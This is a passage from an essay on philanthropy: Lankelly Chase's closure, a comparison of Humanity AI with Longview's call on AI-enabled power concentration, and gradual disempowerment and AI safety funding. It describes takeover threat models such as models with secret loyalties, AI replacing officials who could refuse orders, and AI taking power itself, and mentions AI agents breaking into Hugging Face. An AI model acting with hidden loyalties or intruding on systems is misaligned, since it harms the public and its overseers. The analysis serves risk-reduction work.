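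The framework is therefore likely to be most useful to organisations that have a proven programme but have never worked with a government at scale. A funder could offer them something like the design stage and make it optional for everyone else. The foundation that wants children to read by age eight could give its best tutoring charity five years of unrestricted money at the next board meeting, without a map or worksheet. It would need to study who holds power in the school district only if it wanted the district to take over the tutoring.

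## Lankelly Chase, the foundation that decided to close

In July 2023 Lankelly Chase, a British foundation, announced that it would hand over its whole endowment and close within five years, because it had come to see foundations like itself as part of the problem they were funding work to solve. MacKenzie Scott gives up control of her gifts once she has made them but still chooses the recipients, a choice that Lankelly Chase also decided to give up.

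### Nine behaviours instead of targets

Two grant-making trusts from the 1960s merged in 2004 to form Lankelly Chase. The foundation said it focused on how serious harms cluster: homelessness, drug and alcohol misuse, mental illness, violence and abuse, and chronic poverty (Lankelly Chase, 2015). It called this severe and multiple disadvantage, and it funded research and policy analysis as well as making grants. A man who sleeps rough, drinks and hears voices might stay on the street because the clinic requires him to be sober first, the alcohol service requires him to be housed first, and the hostel won't take drinkers. Fisher's *The complexity of severe and multiple disadvantage* approached such cases through complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts keep adapting to one another.

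The term caught on. *Severe and Multiple Disadvantage* (Lemkes, 2024) dates its arrival in research and policy to 2015, the year of the foundation's report. The paper also traces Changing Futures, a £91.8 million government and National Lottery programme in 15 areas of England, back to research on the subject. Other researchers contributed too, so the foundation's share of the credit is unknown.

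In 2017 the foundation published a list of "system behaviours" that it expected to find wherever a system works well. Lankelly Chase's *System Behaviours* says that hundreds of people helped to identify them.

| Heading | What people do in a healthy system |
|---|---|
| Perspective | See themselves as part of an interconnected whole, share a vision, and recognise one another's strengths |
| Participation | Trust each other enough to disagree, lead at every level, and adapt as they learn |
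| Power | Share power, leave decisions to those closest to the problem, and answer to one another |

The researcher Toby Lowe found the list useful in talks with public officials who pay for services. In Newcastle University's *Reflections on the usefulness of the Lankelly Chase System Behaviours*, he suggested turning the behaviours into questions, such as how far people share power, and working on those with poor answers. He also warned that officials might turn the behaviours into performance targets.

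Ideas Alliance's *Report review* praised the list for having "something for everyone". That breadth is also its weakness, because a list nobody could object to gives a funder little help in choosing between two applicants. A town could do well on all nine behaviours and still have as many people sleeping rough as before.

Lankelly Chase's *Practices and Theories* describes how the foundation replaced outcomes and targets set in advance with "action inquiry", in which staff act, learn from what happens and then decide what to do next. This is close to what Lynn and Coffman call systems emergence.

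### How the grants changed

The foundation also moved decisions about money away from its board. According to Lankelly Chase's *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 March 2024* (2024), teams made up mostly of staff could approve grants of up to £404,817, and outsiders on these teams could have a vote. In one team, an employee could approve £11,879 alone, or £59,394 with a colleague's support.

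Local groups made the decisions in Barking and Dagenham, Oxford, York, Greater Manchester and Gateshead. A member of the foundation's staff had to be present for these decisions until the board dropped the requirement in December 2023.

The 2023–24 grants included a lot of core funding, as well as £15,840 for a deaf festival in Gateshead and £20,000 to explore "the concept of destruction as generative force". A group in Greater Manchester received £613,600 to add members and to ask, "who are we without Lankelly's funding?"

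The foundation's purpose was changing too, and its main subject became philanthropy itself. Its mission in that year's report still mentioned people who suffer mental distress, violence and destitution. A year later, the mission was to help people rethink how wealth and social justice could exist side by side, and to try out the answers.

### The sum and the timetable

Future of Good's *UK's Lankelly Chase foundation to wind down, redistribute $236M within 5 years* put the foundation's assets at £138 million. In its announcement, Lankelly Chase promised to honour existing grants and said it wasn't telling every foundation to close. It also promised £8 million to the Baobab Foundation, a member-led funder for Black and other minority communities. NPC's *How to decide if spending down is right for your foundation* explains that Lankelly Chase rejects the term "spending down", which it takes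 to mean a faster version of ordinary grantmaking. Lankelly Chase wants other people to own or control the capital.

The table shows the foundation's funds and spending, taken from its accounts and, for the latest year, from Civil Society's *Funder publishes plans for final £5m of grants ahead of closure* (2026). Funds are shown after subtracting debts, so they start below £138 million. Spending includes running costs, and the latest figure almost certainly does too.

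| Year to 31 March | Spending | Funds left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | £121.7 million |
| 2024 | £15.7 million | £116.0 million |
| 2025 | £9.1 million | £106.9 million |
| 2026 | £17.7 million | £94 million |

The foundation still plans to close by March 2028. To do so, it must distribute about £47 million a year, more than two and a half times the most it has distributed in any year since the announcement. Transferring the money would be quick, but choosing the recipients has taken longer than planned. The trustees first promised details for the first half of 2025, and later a public update for April 2026. Civil Society's report of December 2026 mentions "significant investment" in the new strategy but names no recipients.

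Lankelly Chase's *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025) shows how slow the process has been. The foundation budgeted £23.0 million for its programmes that year but spent £6.5 million. It awarded £6.3 million in grants and spent £2.5 million on staff, governance and offices, or 40p for every pound it granted. It had not yet released the £8 million for Baobab, although Civil Society had described the transfer as under way in 2023.

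The commitment to close looks real, though. The foundation has awarded nearly £20 million in extra grants to wind up its old programmes, and most of its staff have left. It has also sold its share funds and put most of the money into bonds that mature in time for the closure.

### The argument about the funder's own power

The trustees' case for closing the foundation applies an older criticism of systems change, that funders try to change everyone's power except their own. The case has five steps.

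1. The distribution of power helps to hold social problems in place, which is why FSG made it one of the six conditions.
2. Foundations hold some of this power. Lankelly Chase's trustees listed what funders get to decide: how to define a problem, which methods are relevant, how much risk is acceptable, which organisations are legitimate, and who is fit to hold wealth.
3. A foundation that keeps all this power while working on other people's therefore leaves part of the system as it was.
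4. The endowment came from an economy that does some of the damage, and remains invested in it. The foundation calls this economy "colonial capitalism".
5. Reform won't solve the problem, because institutions reproduce their own logic whoever runs them. The foundation should therefore hand over its wealth and close.

Many people accept the third step without going on to the fifth. In 2018, Bamdad and Mann complained in *Systems Change with an Equity Lens* that the dominant approaches neglected race. Two years later, Petty and Leach wrote in *Systems Change & Deep Equity* that systems change without a deep commitment to equity is "dangerous", because it can do harm and leaves critical parts of a system unchanged. They also said that work on equity without systems change isn't effective enough, so they were trying to improve the systems-change approach.

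Some participants in the 2023 evaluation of the Shifting Systems Initiative were more hostile, and saw systems change itself as technocratic or colonial. Their criticism is understandable, because a rich foundation's staff and consultants map other people's lives, choose where to intervene, and act.

The first three steps are persuasive, and the residents who rejected the California Endowment's first plan made much the same point. But these steps only show that a foundation should share its decisions, which Lankelly Chase was already doing in five places. The best reason to go further and give away the endowment is that a board can withdraw power it has delegated but can't take back money it has given away. When Lankelly Chase later wound up its programmes, the board dissolved the staff teams and took back the teams' power over grants. The local groups kept theirs only because the board allowed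 it.

The fourth step is somewhat persuasive, but closing one foundation does little to address the problem. Lankelly Chase says that most of the £90 billion held by Britain's 300 largest foundations is invested in markets that make climate change worse. Its own remaining £94 million is about 0.1% of the £90 billion, and the new owners will also have to keep the money somewhere until they spend it.

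The fifth step is the weakest. If the people who run a foundation can vote to abolish their own jobs, they can presumably also vote for less drastic reforms. The trustees wrote of "feedback loops" that reinforce oppression, but their list of funders' powers doesn't show how any of the loops works. In one plausible loop, funders prefer organisations with a track record, and organisations build that record with earlier grants, so the same ones keep winning grants. A foundation can weaken that loop by funding new groups every year, which requires it to stay open.

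### What closing gives up

Purkis's *Lankelly Chase and the future of charitable foundations* (2025) is the fullest critique of the decision. Purkis points out that the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights took decades, and that future campaigners who will need a foundation can't take part in the decision to close it.

How much this matters depends on how much good money can do now compared with later. If £138 million earned 4% a year above inflation, a foundation could spend about £5.5 million a year for ever, or about £31 million a year for five years and then nothing. To prefer the second option, its trustees have to believe that £1 spent today does more good than £1.48 spent in ten years' time. That may be true of climate change, where early action prevents later damage. In Civil Society's *Is it positive that funders are shutting their doors for good?* (2023), Carol Mack,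 who heads the Association of Charitable Foundations, distinguished this kind of problem from lasting needs such as education. Severe and multiple disadvantage looks more like a lasting need.

A foundation that closes also loses the chance to use what it has learned. Lankelly Chase has published an open-access account of its innovations and mistakes, but other funders will have to act on it.

Handing over decisions doesn't guarantee better ones, either. The foundation wants money to "flow freely" to people working for social justice, and Purkis replies that someone still has to decide who gets it. A community board choosing between a women's refuge and a youth club would probably know more about both than a trustee in London, but its members might also be friends with the people who run one of them. Lankelly Chase's local groups could have provided evidence on which effect is stronger, but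 only if their grants were compared with those that staff chose.

Large endowments can also protect unpopular or unproven work. In Civil Society's *Large foundations must ‘be braver’ and ‘take risks others cannot’* (2026), a strategist at Wellcome, which has £39.9 billion, argues that financial and political independence lets a foundation take a long view and back ideas before anyone has proved them. This is a good argument for keeping some permanent foundations. But the same independence means a foundation doesn't have to answer to the people it affects, which is what Lankelly Chase objected to.

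Purkis also doubts that the closure is charitable in law, since opposing capitalism is not a charitable purpose. In the accounts they approved five months later, the trustees say their new strategy will focus on the more conventional aims of education and making charities more effective, but they still don't explain why closing is the best way to pursue them.

### How grantees and other funders reacted

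Richard Garside, whose Centre for Crime and Justice Studies had received money from Lankelly Chase, was sceptical. He wrote that the foundation could abolish itself but not "the dynamics of capital accumulation it finds so troubling", and that the new owners would face the same dilemmas. He feared the money would end up scattered and diminished. A Scottish community newsletter published a warmer response when it reprinted Armour's *Colonial capitalism* (2023), describing how easily local development trusts had once got small grants from Lankelly Chase to test ideas, some of which everyone expected to fail.

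In 2024–25 Lankelly Chase gave £2.3 million in final grants to organisations that critically relied on its money or had precarious finances. The grants gave them more time, but they will still have to replace that income.

Mack defended the trustees' right to spend their capital, which many foundations can't legally do. Mack also pointed out that Lankelly Chase and the Albert Hunt Trust, which announced its own closure soon afterwards, together accounted for only 0.4% of giving by the 300 largest foundations in 2020–21.

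Other funders have made different choices. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation acknowledged the colonial roots of its endowment and promised to pay for a deeper investigation. The Blagrave Trust, which funds work with young people, plans to use most of its assets within ten years, according to Civil Society's *National funder shifts to place-based grantmaking and considers long-term future* (2026). Gower Street, a family foundation, had planned to close in 2030, and Lankelly Chase gave it £5,000 to host a discussion group on spending down. Civil Society's *Grantmaker to continue operating after £11m funding boost* (2026) reports that Gower Street has since accepted about £11 million from another funder and delayed its closure.

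### Did systems thinking cause it?

Lankelly Chase's funding decisions clearly changed, and systems thinking came before the change, unlike the six conditions in the Californian cases. The trustees say the decision to close grew out of what they learned from their inquiries and grantees. A list of behaviours that begins with seeing oneself as part of a larger whole and ends with sharing power could well lead a board to examine its own position.

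Like Lankelly Chase, the California Endowment and the Hilton Foundation worked on systems, but they have kept their endowments. The Albert Hunt Trust decided to close because rising demand for its grants had already put it on course to run out of money. Systems thinking is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a foundation to close.

Lankelly Chase stood out for its view of capitalism. Its chief executive, Julian Corner, called philanthropy "a function of colonial capitalism", a belief that doesn't follow from feedback loops or complexity theory. There were other influences too. The foundation said that the ease of deciding to fund Baobab had "helped pave the way", and Mack noted that the murder of George Floyd and the pandemic had sharpened funders' attention to race. Most likely, systems thinking led the trustees to examine their own role, and their politics led them to close.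 Board papers from before July 2023 could show whether they seriously considered anything short of closing.

### Has anyone benefited?

It is too early to tell whether the closure will leave people better off, because most of the money hasn't moved. It may also be hard to tell later, because the foundation stopped setting outcomes in advance, which leaves no forecast to check, and it won't exist after March 2028 to commission an evaluation.

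The trustees could still fix this by spending half a percent of the remaining money, about £470,000, on independent researchers to follow the new owners and the former grantees until 2033. Before handing over the rest, they could also write down what they expect the new owners to do that a foundation would not have done.

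## Two AI programmes compared: Humanity AI and Longview's call on power concentration

Lankelly Chase decided that foundations like itself had too much power over other people's lives. In October 2025 ten American foundations made a similar complaint about companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Their coalition, Humanity AI, committed $500 million over five years to giving the public more say in how AI develops. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, invited proposals for stopping a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Both programmes address AI's effects on institutions and power, but few projects could qualify for both.

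### Humanity AI's two kinds of grant

The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead the coalition. The other members are the Ford, Packard, Mellon, Mozilla, Lumina, Kapor and Doris Duke foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. According to AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*, each member must make grants in at least one of five areas. The descriptions below combine MacArthur's launch announcement with Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

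| Area | What the members want |
|---|---|
| Democracy | Openness about how institutions use AI, trustworthy information, free expression |
| Education | AI that serves the interests of all students |
| Humanities and culture | Protection for artists and creators against the theft of their work |
| Labor and economy | AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them |
| Security | High standards for those who build and use AI, from driverless cars to lending decisions |

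These are subjects more than problems, so a museum's project on AI art and a campaign against automated lending would both count. Some members hardly had to change what they funded to take part, since Mellon already funded the humanities and Lumina already funded education.

The coalition makes two kinds of grant. Aligned grants, which began in autumn 2025, come from each member's own budget. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that members make these on their own, with input from the group. Pooled grants come from a shared fund that started paying out in 2026. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the organisation behind the Shifting Systems Initiative, manages this fund for the coalition as its fiscal sponsor. The launch announcements don't give the fund's size, so outsiders can't tell how the $500 million divides between aligned and pooled grants.

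The pooled fund announced its first grants on May 12, 2026, with ten organisations receiving $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which does policy research on holding the AI industry to account; the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI; and Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI. The research institute Data & Society runs AI Civics with the Digital Public Library of America.

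That makes $8 million for 12 organisations. Members published different versions of the announcement, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, so it is easy to miscount. Omidyar Network names seven of the $500,000 grantees, the Mellon Foundation nine, and the Ford Foundation all ten. The $18 million in the title also includes $10 million for an open call that hadn't started yet. The ten identical grants suggest that the fund was sharing money among organisations its members respected rather than working out what each piece of work would cost.

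Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on September 10, with a deadline of October 21. It covered education, labor and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It left out democracy and security, the two areas closest to the question of who controls AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited communities to set rules for AI, build AI that they control, or resist AI that they feel others have imposed on them. A group of workers could apply for money to campaign for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace. Projects that mainly do research, teach people to use AI or promote particular tools didn't qualify.

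Applicants could request between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, and the fund promised to pay upfront where feasible. The $10 million could fund between 10 and 133 grants.

### How much of the $500 million is new?

One year into the five-year programme, the pooled fund had announced less than 4% of the total. Later rounds may be larger, but much of the rest will probably have to come from aligned grants, which are harder to identify as new money. When the MacArthur Foundation announced its first $10 million of aligned grants in February 2026, it said the coalition would drive "more than $500 million in new investments".

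The members had been paying for this kind of work for years. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes an older programme that supported AI governance, research and journalism, with general operating support whenever possible. Ford's first grant for the Pulitzer Center's training on AI dates from April 2024, according to the Ford Foundation's *For the AI Spotlight Series to train 1,000 journalists*. Another Ford record, Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, shows a year of money for AI Now from November 2025. Three organisations received both pooled money and grants from individual members:

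| Organisation | From members' own budgets | From the pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million from MacArthur, $367,500 from Ford | $500,000 |
| Data & Society | $500,000 from MacArthur | $3 million for AI Civics, with its library partner |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million from MacArthur, $525,000 from Ford | $500,000 |

Half of the first pooled round went to these three and the library partner. This isn't necessarily relabelling, because a good grantee can do more with more money. AP reports that MacArthur was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center as part of the effort, and at least the increase appears to be new money. But if a member counts a grant that it would have renewed anyway, that grant adds to the $500 million total without funding any additional work.

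The members could reach the total that way without much trouble. An equal split of the $500 million would be $10 million per member per year. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told Fast Company that his foundation has $9 billion in assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For MacArthur, that would be around $450 million, or 45 times its equal share.

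There is no baseline for judging how much of the $500 million commitment is new. Suppose the ten members were already spending $60 million a year on this kind of work. Five more years at that rate would have cost $300 million, so only $200 million would be new. If they were spending $20 million a year, $400 million would be new. The new share is probably well above zero, since MacArthur was also hiring a director for a new programme on AI and the workforce. The members could settle this by publishing what each spent on AI in 2024.

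### The danger Longview describes

Longview Philanthropy starts from a much narrower problem. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes three mechanisms by which AI could put a few people in charge of everyone else.

They call one of these "coalition substitution and institutional capture". People who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom can refuse. If AI does most of their jobs, much of that protection disappears. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials to cooperate, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI replaces 18 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 81%. In Meadows's terms, the officials' refusals are a counteracting loop, since worse orders provoke more of them, though Longview doesn't describe it that way.

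Another mechanism is exclusive access. The people who control the most advanced AI could keep it for themselves and use it for military research, hacking, legal strategy or persuasion. They could also use it to develop better AI, which would extend their lead.

The last is a model with "singular loyalties", which serves one person or a small group ahead of the law and everyone else. If the loyalty is secret, a government department could buy such a model to help with procurement without knowing that it slightly favours the companies of those it serves. Longview worries about millions of these small nudges across governments and markets.

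Longview says it has no detailed forecasts, but thinks hard-to-reverse steps toward concentrated power could plausibly come within five years. It also fears that this concentration would last. Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies, citizens rebel or a foreign power intervenes, but a regime with overwhelming AI might survive all three.

### What Longview wanted to fund

The call, which closed on July 2, 2026, has twelve priority areas, in no order of importance.

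| Priority area | Example of work that would fit |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Designing institutions that keep control of AI distributed |
| Situation monitoring | Tracking how AI companies' relations with governments change |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Finding ways to detect a model's hidden loyalties |
| Frontier company policies | Working out which systems companies should refuse to give governments |
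| Law-following AI | Deciding when AI should refuse an order that looks lawful |
| Oversight of AI in government | Making agencies keep AI agents' logs as official records |
| Autonomous weapons | Planning chains of command that don't give one person control |
| Mass surveillance | Drafting model laws on AI surveillance at home |
| Political economy | Studying what happens if governments no longer depend on citizens' taxes |
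| AI tools for citizens | Building research tools for journalists, judges and campaigners |
| Computing power in democracies | Analysing how the location of data centres affects who holds power |
| Field-building | Training and mentoring people who are new to the subject |

Longview wanted proposals to be targeted, rapid, ambitious and forward-looking. A targeted proposal addresses a specific way that AI could concentrate power, or a defence against it. Work on existing inequalities, general technology policy or AI safety is not targeted enough. A rapid proposal produces something useful within months. An ambitious one aims to do more than hold meetings or add slightly to the academic literature, and a forward-looking one plans for much better AI than existed in mid-2026.

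Longview's call covers twelve areas, from tax policy to weapons, but narrows them by requiring applicants to name a mechanism. In the mass surveillance area, for example, an applicant who wanted to study police cameras would have to explain how they help someone take or keep extreme power. This requirement restricts some areas less than others. Better research tools for journalists would be useful in almost any future, so it is hard to see which proposals for them Longview could reject as off-topic.

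The area on computing power raises a bigger problem. Longview wants allied democracies to build more computing power, so that no single country holds it all and authoritarian rivals stay behind. But this could also enrich the companies and strengthen the governments that other parts of the call are meant to restrain. Whether it helps depends on whether the greater danger is foreign or domestic, and Longview leaves that open. It does acknowledge a similar risk with tools for checking models for secret loyalties, since a state could misuse those tools to control how companies train AI.

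Typical grants were to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible for successful projects. Individuals who wanted to move into the field could apply for career funding, usually for about three months. The grant application included a project proposal of only 300 words, whereas Co-Impact's partners spend 100 hours applying.

In late November 2026, Longview's page for the call listed no awards. Longview may have made some without announcing them, since it planned to assess proposals as they arrived. Until it publishes its awards, outsiders can't check whether it held applicants to its own standards.

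### An earlier attempt

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made a call on this danger before Longview did, offering up to $4 million in 2024. The institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists the money as allocated to 13 projects, an average of at most about $308,000 each.

The projects are quite different. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. Formation Research is trying to forecast how likely power structures are to become permanent, and OpenMined is building a system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query. The institute says it wanted to find out who was working on the problem as well as fund them, which may explain the variety.

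The institute warned applicants that it would probably reject projects that simply strengthened existing checks on power, because it wanted new ideas for problems specific to AI. Longview accepts defences that have nothing to do with AI, and its position seems better. If the fear is that officials will no longer be there to refuse an order, stronger courts may be one of the best protections, even if the idea is old.

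The institute also included the possibility that AI itself takes power and leaves no human in charge. Longview treats AI safety as a neighbouring subject but asks applicants to consider whether their work could worsen that kind of risk.

### How the two programmes differ

| | Humanity AI | Longview's call |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A few companies and their leaders decide how AI develops | A small group could use AI to gain durable control over everyone else |
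| Mechanism | General: the people AI affects have too little say | Specific: replaced officials, exclusive access, loyal models |
| Length of grants | Up to three years in the open call | Usually 6 to 18 months |
| Who decides | Members for aligned grants; a joint fund for the rest | Longview's staff recommend, and donors or Longview's own funds pay |
| What would count as failure | No targets in the grant announcements | Predictions for each grant, written for donors |

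A teachers' union that wants rules for AI in schools fits Humanity AI's open call well, but Longview would almost certainly consider it off topic. Longview wants to fund laboratories that look for secret loyalties in AI models, but Humanity AI's call excludes that work both because it is pure research and because it falls outside the call's three areas. The programmes come closest on labor. Humanity AI wants to protect workers for their own sake, while Longview fears that a government that gets its income from AI will stop needing its citizens.

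Longview's precision has the advantage of making its programme easier to criticise. If someone showed that armies will keep humans in most roles, or that secret loyalties are easy to detect, Longview would have a reason to move its money. It's difficult to imagine a finding that would make Humanity AI drop the idea that people should have more say. But because Longview focuses narrowly on small groups gaining control, it may overlook the danger of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little without anyone planning it. Humanity AI's unions, newsrooms and schools might protect well against that, even if nobody chose them for that reason.

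These views partly explain the length of the grants. A funder that expects irreversible steps within five years will want results soon, and short grants let it drop weak projects. Short grants suit a test for hidden loyalties better than a campaign for new rules on government records, which could easily take longer than 18 months. They also make it hard to hire. If a new organisation with a one-year grant takes three months to find staff, it has to start asking for a renewal almost as soon as they settle in. Longview says it is open to long projects, but an applicant can't offer someone a three-year contract on that basis.

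Neither programme gives the people affected the final say over grants. Humanity AI wants communities to be "setting the agenda, not just informing it", and they may do so within each project. But the fund chose the three subjects and the kinds of work it would pay for before any community applied. It therefore kept the power to define the problem, which Lankelly Chase's trustees listed among the powers that foundations hold.

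Longview makes no such promise. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, at least two members of its team must consider a grant exceptional before they recommend it to donors. Leaving these decisions to a few advisers and rich people is somewhat at odds with the aim of preventing concentrated power, though the sums are far too small to make them a threat.

Longview has the better procedure for recognising failure. Its staff write down the best case against each grant and numerical predictions about what it will achieve, and later ask whether they would make the same grant again. This is close to the dated forecast that was missing in Los Angeles and at the California Endowment. However, the predictions go to donors, and those who paid for a grant had already agreed with the recommendation. Longview also practises "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for a few big successes.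 A failed project is then no evidence against the strategy, so Longview would need to say how many successes it expects, and by when.

Even with perfect records, Longview couldn't show directly that its programme had prevented a takeover. If the chance of one in the next five years is 5%, and the grants reduce it to 4%, the most likely outcome is no takeover, with or without the grants. Longview would have to judge its grants by smaller steps, such as an AI company letting outsiders audit its models for hidden loyalties. Humanity AI has an easier task, because it can check whether a school district has adopted the rules its teachers wrote.

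### Is this systems change?

Neither funder mentions Meadows, the six conditions or any of the other frameworks in its announcements or calls. Longview asks for a theory of change and describes field-building as "high-leverage", but many funders who haven't read Meadows use the same terms. Longview traces its approach to venture capital.

There is more reason to suspect a link to systems change at Humanity AI. In *Who Controls AI?*, Siegel Family Endowment hopes the open call will find people who can "shift narratives" and expand who has power over AI. Power and beliefs are two of the six conditions of systems change. Ford and Packard have funded the Shifting Systems Initiative, and the Omidyars' organisations helped develop system mapping. The pooled fund also follows some of the initiative's advice, since applicants to the open call could reach ten foundations with one application and ask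 for three years of funding.

It's reasonable to infer that some of the vocabulary, and perhaps the preference for pooled funding, came from this background, but not to infer much more. A fiscal sponsor handles money for many projects without supplying their ideas, and people talked about power long before FSG did. The coalition's leaders also gave more immediate reasons. AP reports that Omidyar Network's president, Michele Jawando, pointed to the influence of technology companies and the Trump administration's cuts to regulation. A foundation could respond to both without a systems-change framework.

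Longview's call is closer to Forrester's original method than Humanity AI is. Forrester wanted to know what inside a system causes a problem before anyone chose where to intervene, and Longview attempts to explain this with its account of disappearing officials. That account has no model or numbers behind it, so it is still a hypothesis.

### What anyone can judge so far

Only one of the three questions, whether funding decisions changed, has even a partial answer. Humanity AI created a new fund and paid out $8 million from it. Finding out whether its members changed their own grants would require the missing baseline, which a patient researcher could rebuild from their grant records. Longview changed what it asked applicants for, but without a list of awards, the call shows only what Longview intended to fund.

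It is too early to say whether a framework changed either programme's decisions. Humanity AI's board papers from before October 2025 would be evidence if they showed staff using one to choose the five areas or to turn something down. At Longview, the evidence would be proposals that staff liked but rejected because they didn't address a mechanism. If the winners are organisations that Longview's donors already supported, the analysis mattered less than the call suggests.

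Nobody can yet say whether either programme has left people better off. Longview's shortest grants could end in 2027, and its predictions would then be worth checking if it published them. Some projects from Humanity AI's open call may run until 2029 or later.

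## Choosing grants on structural AI risk

A structural AI risk comes from how AI changes institutions, incentives and the distribution of power, rather than from any single accident or misuse. The best-known is gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone trying to take power, because companies, officials and customers may each find it convenient to let AI do a little more. Longview's call is instead about people who might use AI to take power.

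Structural AI risk is an awkward problem for funders because there is no culprit to expose or faulty product to fix, and each step toward harm may look like an improvement. Money for AI safety is also growing faster than the number of people who decide how to spend it.

### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because none of these systems can run without people. Consumers have money mainly because employers need workers, and labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and, as Longview also stresses, people to carry out orders. If AI does the work, employers and governments need people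 less.

The authors describe several amplifying loops. The central one looks roughly like this:

*more AI doing people's jobs → more profit for the companies that use it → more lobbying and advertising in favour of AI → fewer limits and more public acceptance → more AI doing people's jobs*

Another feedback loop involves taxes. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Citizens then find it harder to win laws that protect their role in the economy, and the state comes to depend on AI even more.

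Culture also has feedback loops, because what AI systems produce ends up in the data that trains later ones. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and journalists wrote about it. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Their most useful warning for a funder is that repairing one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A grant to promote this policy could achieve all its goals and still leave people with less power.

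### Objections

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice AI replacing human decision-making, they will struggle to stop it, because a company or country that insists on slower human decisions falls behind its competitors. This argument is convincing for armies and trading firms, but less so for schools and hospitals, where voters could decide to keep people in charge and pay the extra cost.

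People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. The paper's counterexample is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But this is only one example, and many aristocrats stayed rich for generations.

Others would say that if AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them to protect human influence. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence over society even if every system follows its instructions. But it also suggests building AI delegates to argue for people's interests, which partly relies on the same hope.

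*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and power grids need working governments and markets. A society in serious trouble might also build AI more slowly, which would create a balancing feedback loop.

For a funder, the biggest weakness is that nobody knows how strong the loops are. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified graph in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. If that is right, good wages today are not reassuring, but then the theory fits good news as well as it fits bad news. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic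 necessities. A chain like this is easier to check because a funder can ask how long each step should take.

### What the authors would fund

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work and are frank about the limits of each.

| Kind of work | What a grant could pay for | Limit they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Tracking AI's share of GDP, or how much popular content people still make | There is no outside standard for how well a whole society serves people |
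| Limiting AI's influence | Rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue | Such limits are costly, so companies and countries will try to get around them |
| Strengthening people's influence | Faster democratic processes, forecasting tools, AI delegates | More direct control over the state could expose it to harmful shifts in culture |
| Aligning whole systems | Basic research on how people and AI can share institutions | Nobody has a compelling picture of success |

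"Gradual Disempowerment" states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A funder therefore has to choose among partial measures, and the paper gives no method for choosing among them.

### Who has the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its staff write in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The table gives rough estimates, based on public information, of how much the main funders give to AI safety.

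| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders give through one another. Longview's 2026 figure is an estimate made by doubling its figure for the first half of the year. Even so, the total has probably more than tripled in a year.

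Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Only some of this money will go to AI safety.

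The new money makes the people who scrutinise AI companies financially dependent on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, a safety organisation with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, helped OpenAI investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for developers. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the big donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. A funder could protect its grantees by paying several years of support upfront, as MacKenzie Scott in effect does.

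### Too few people to give it away

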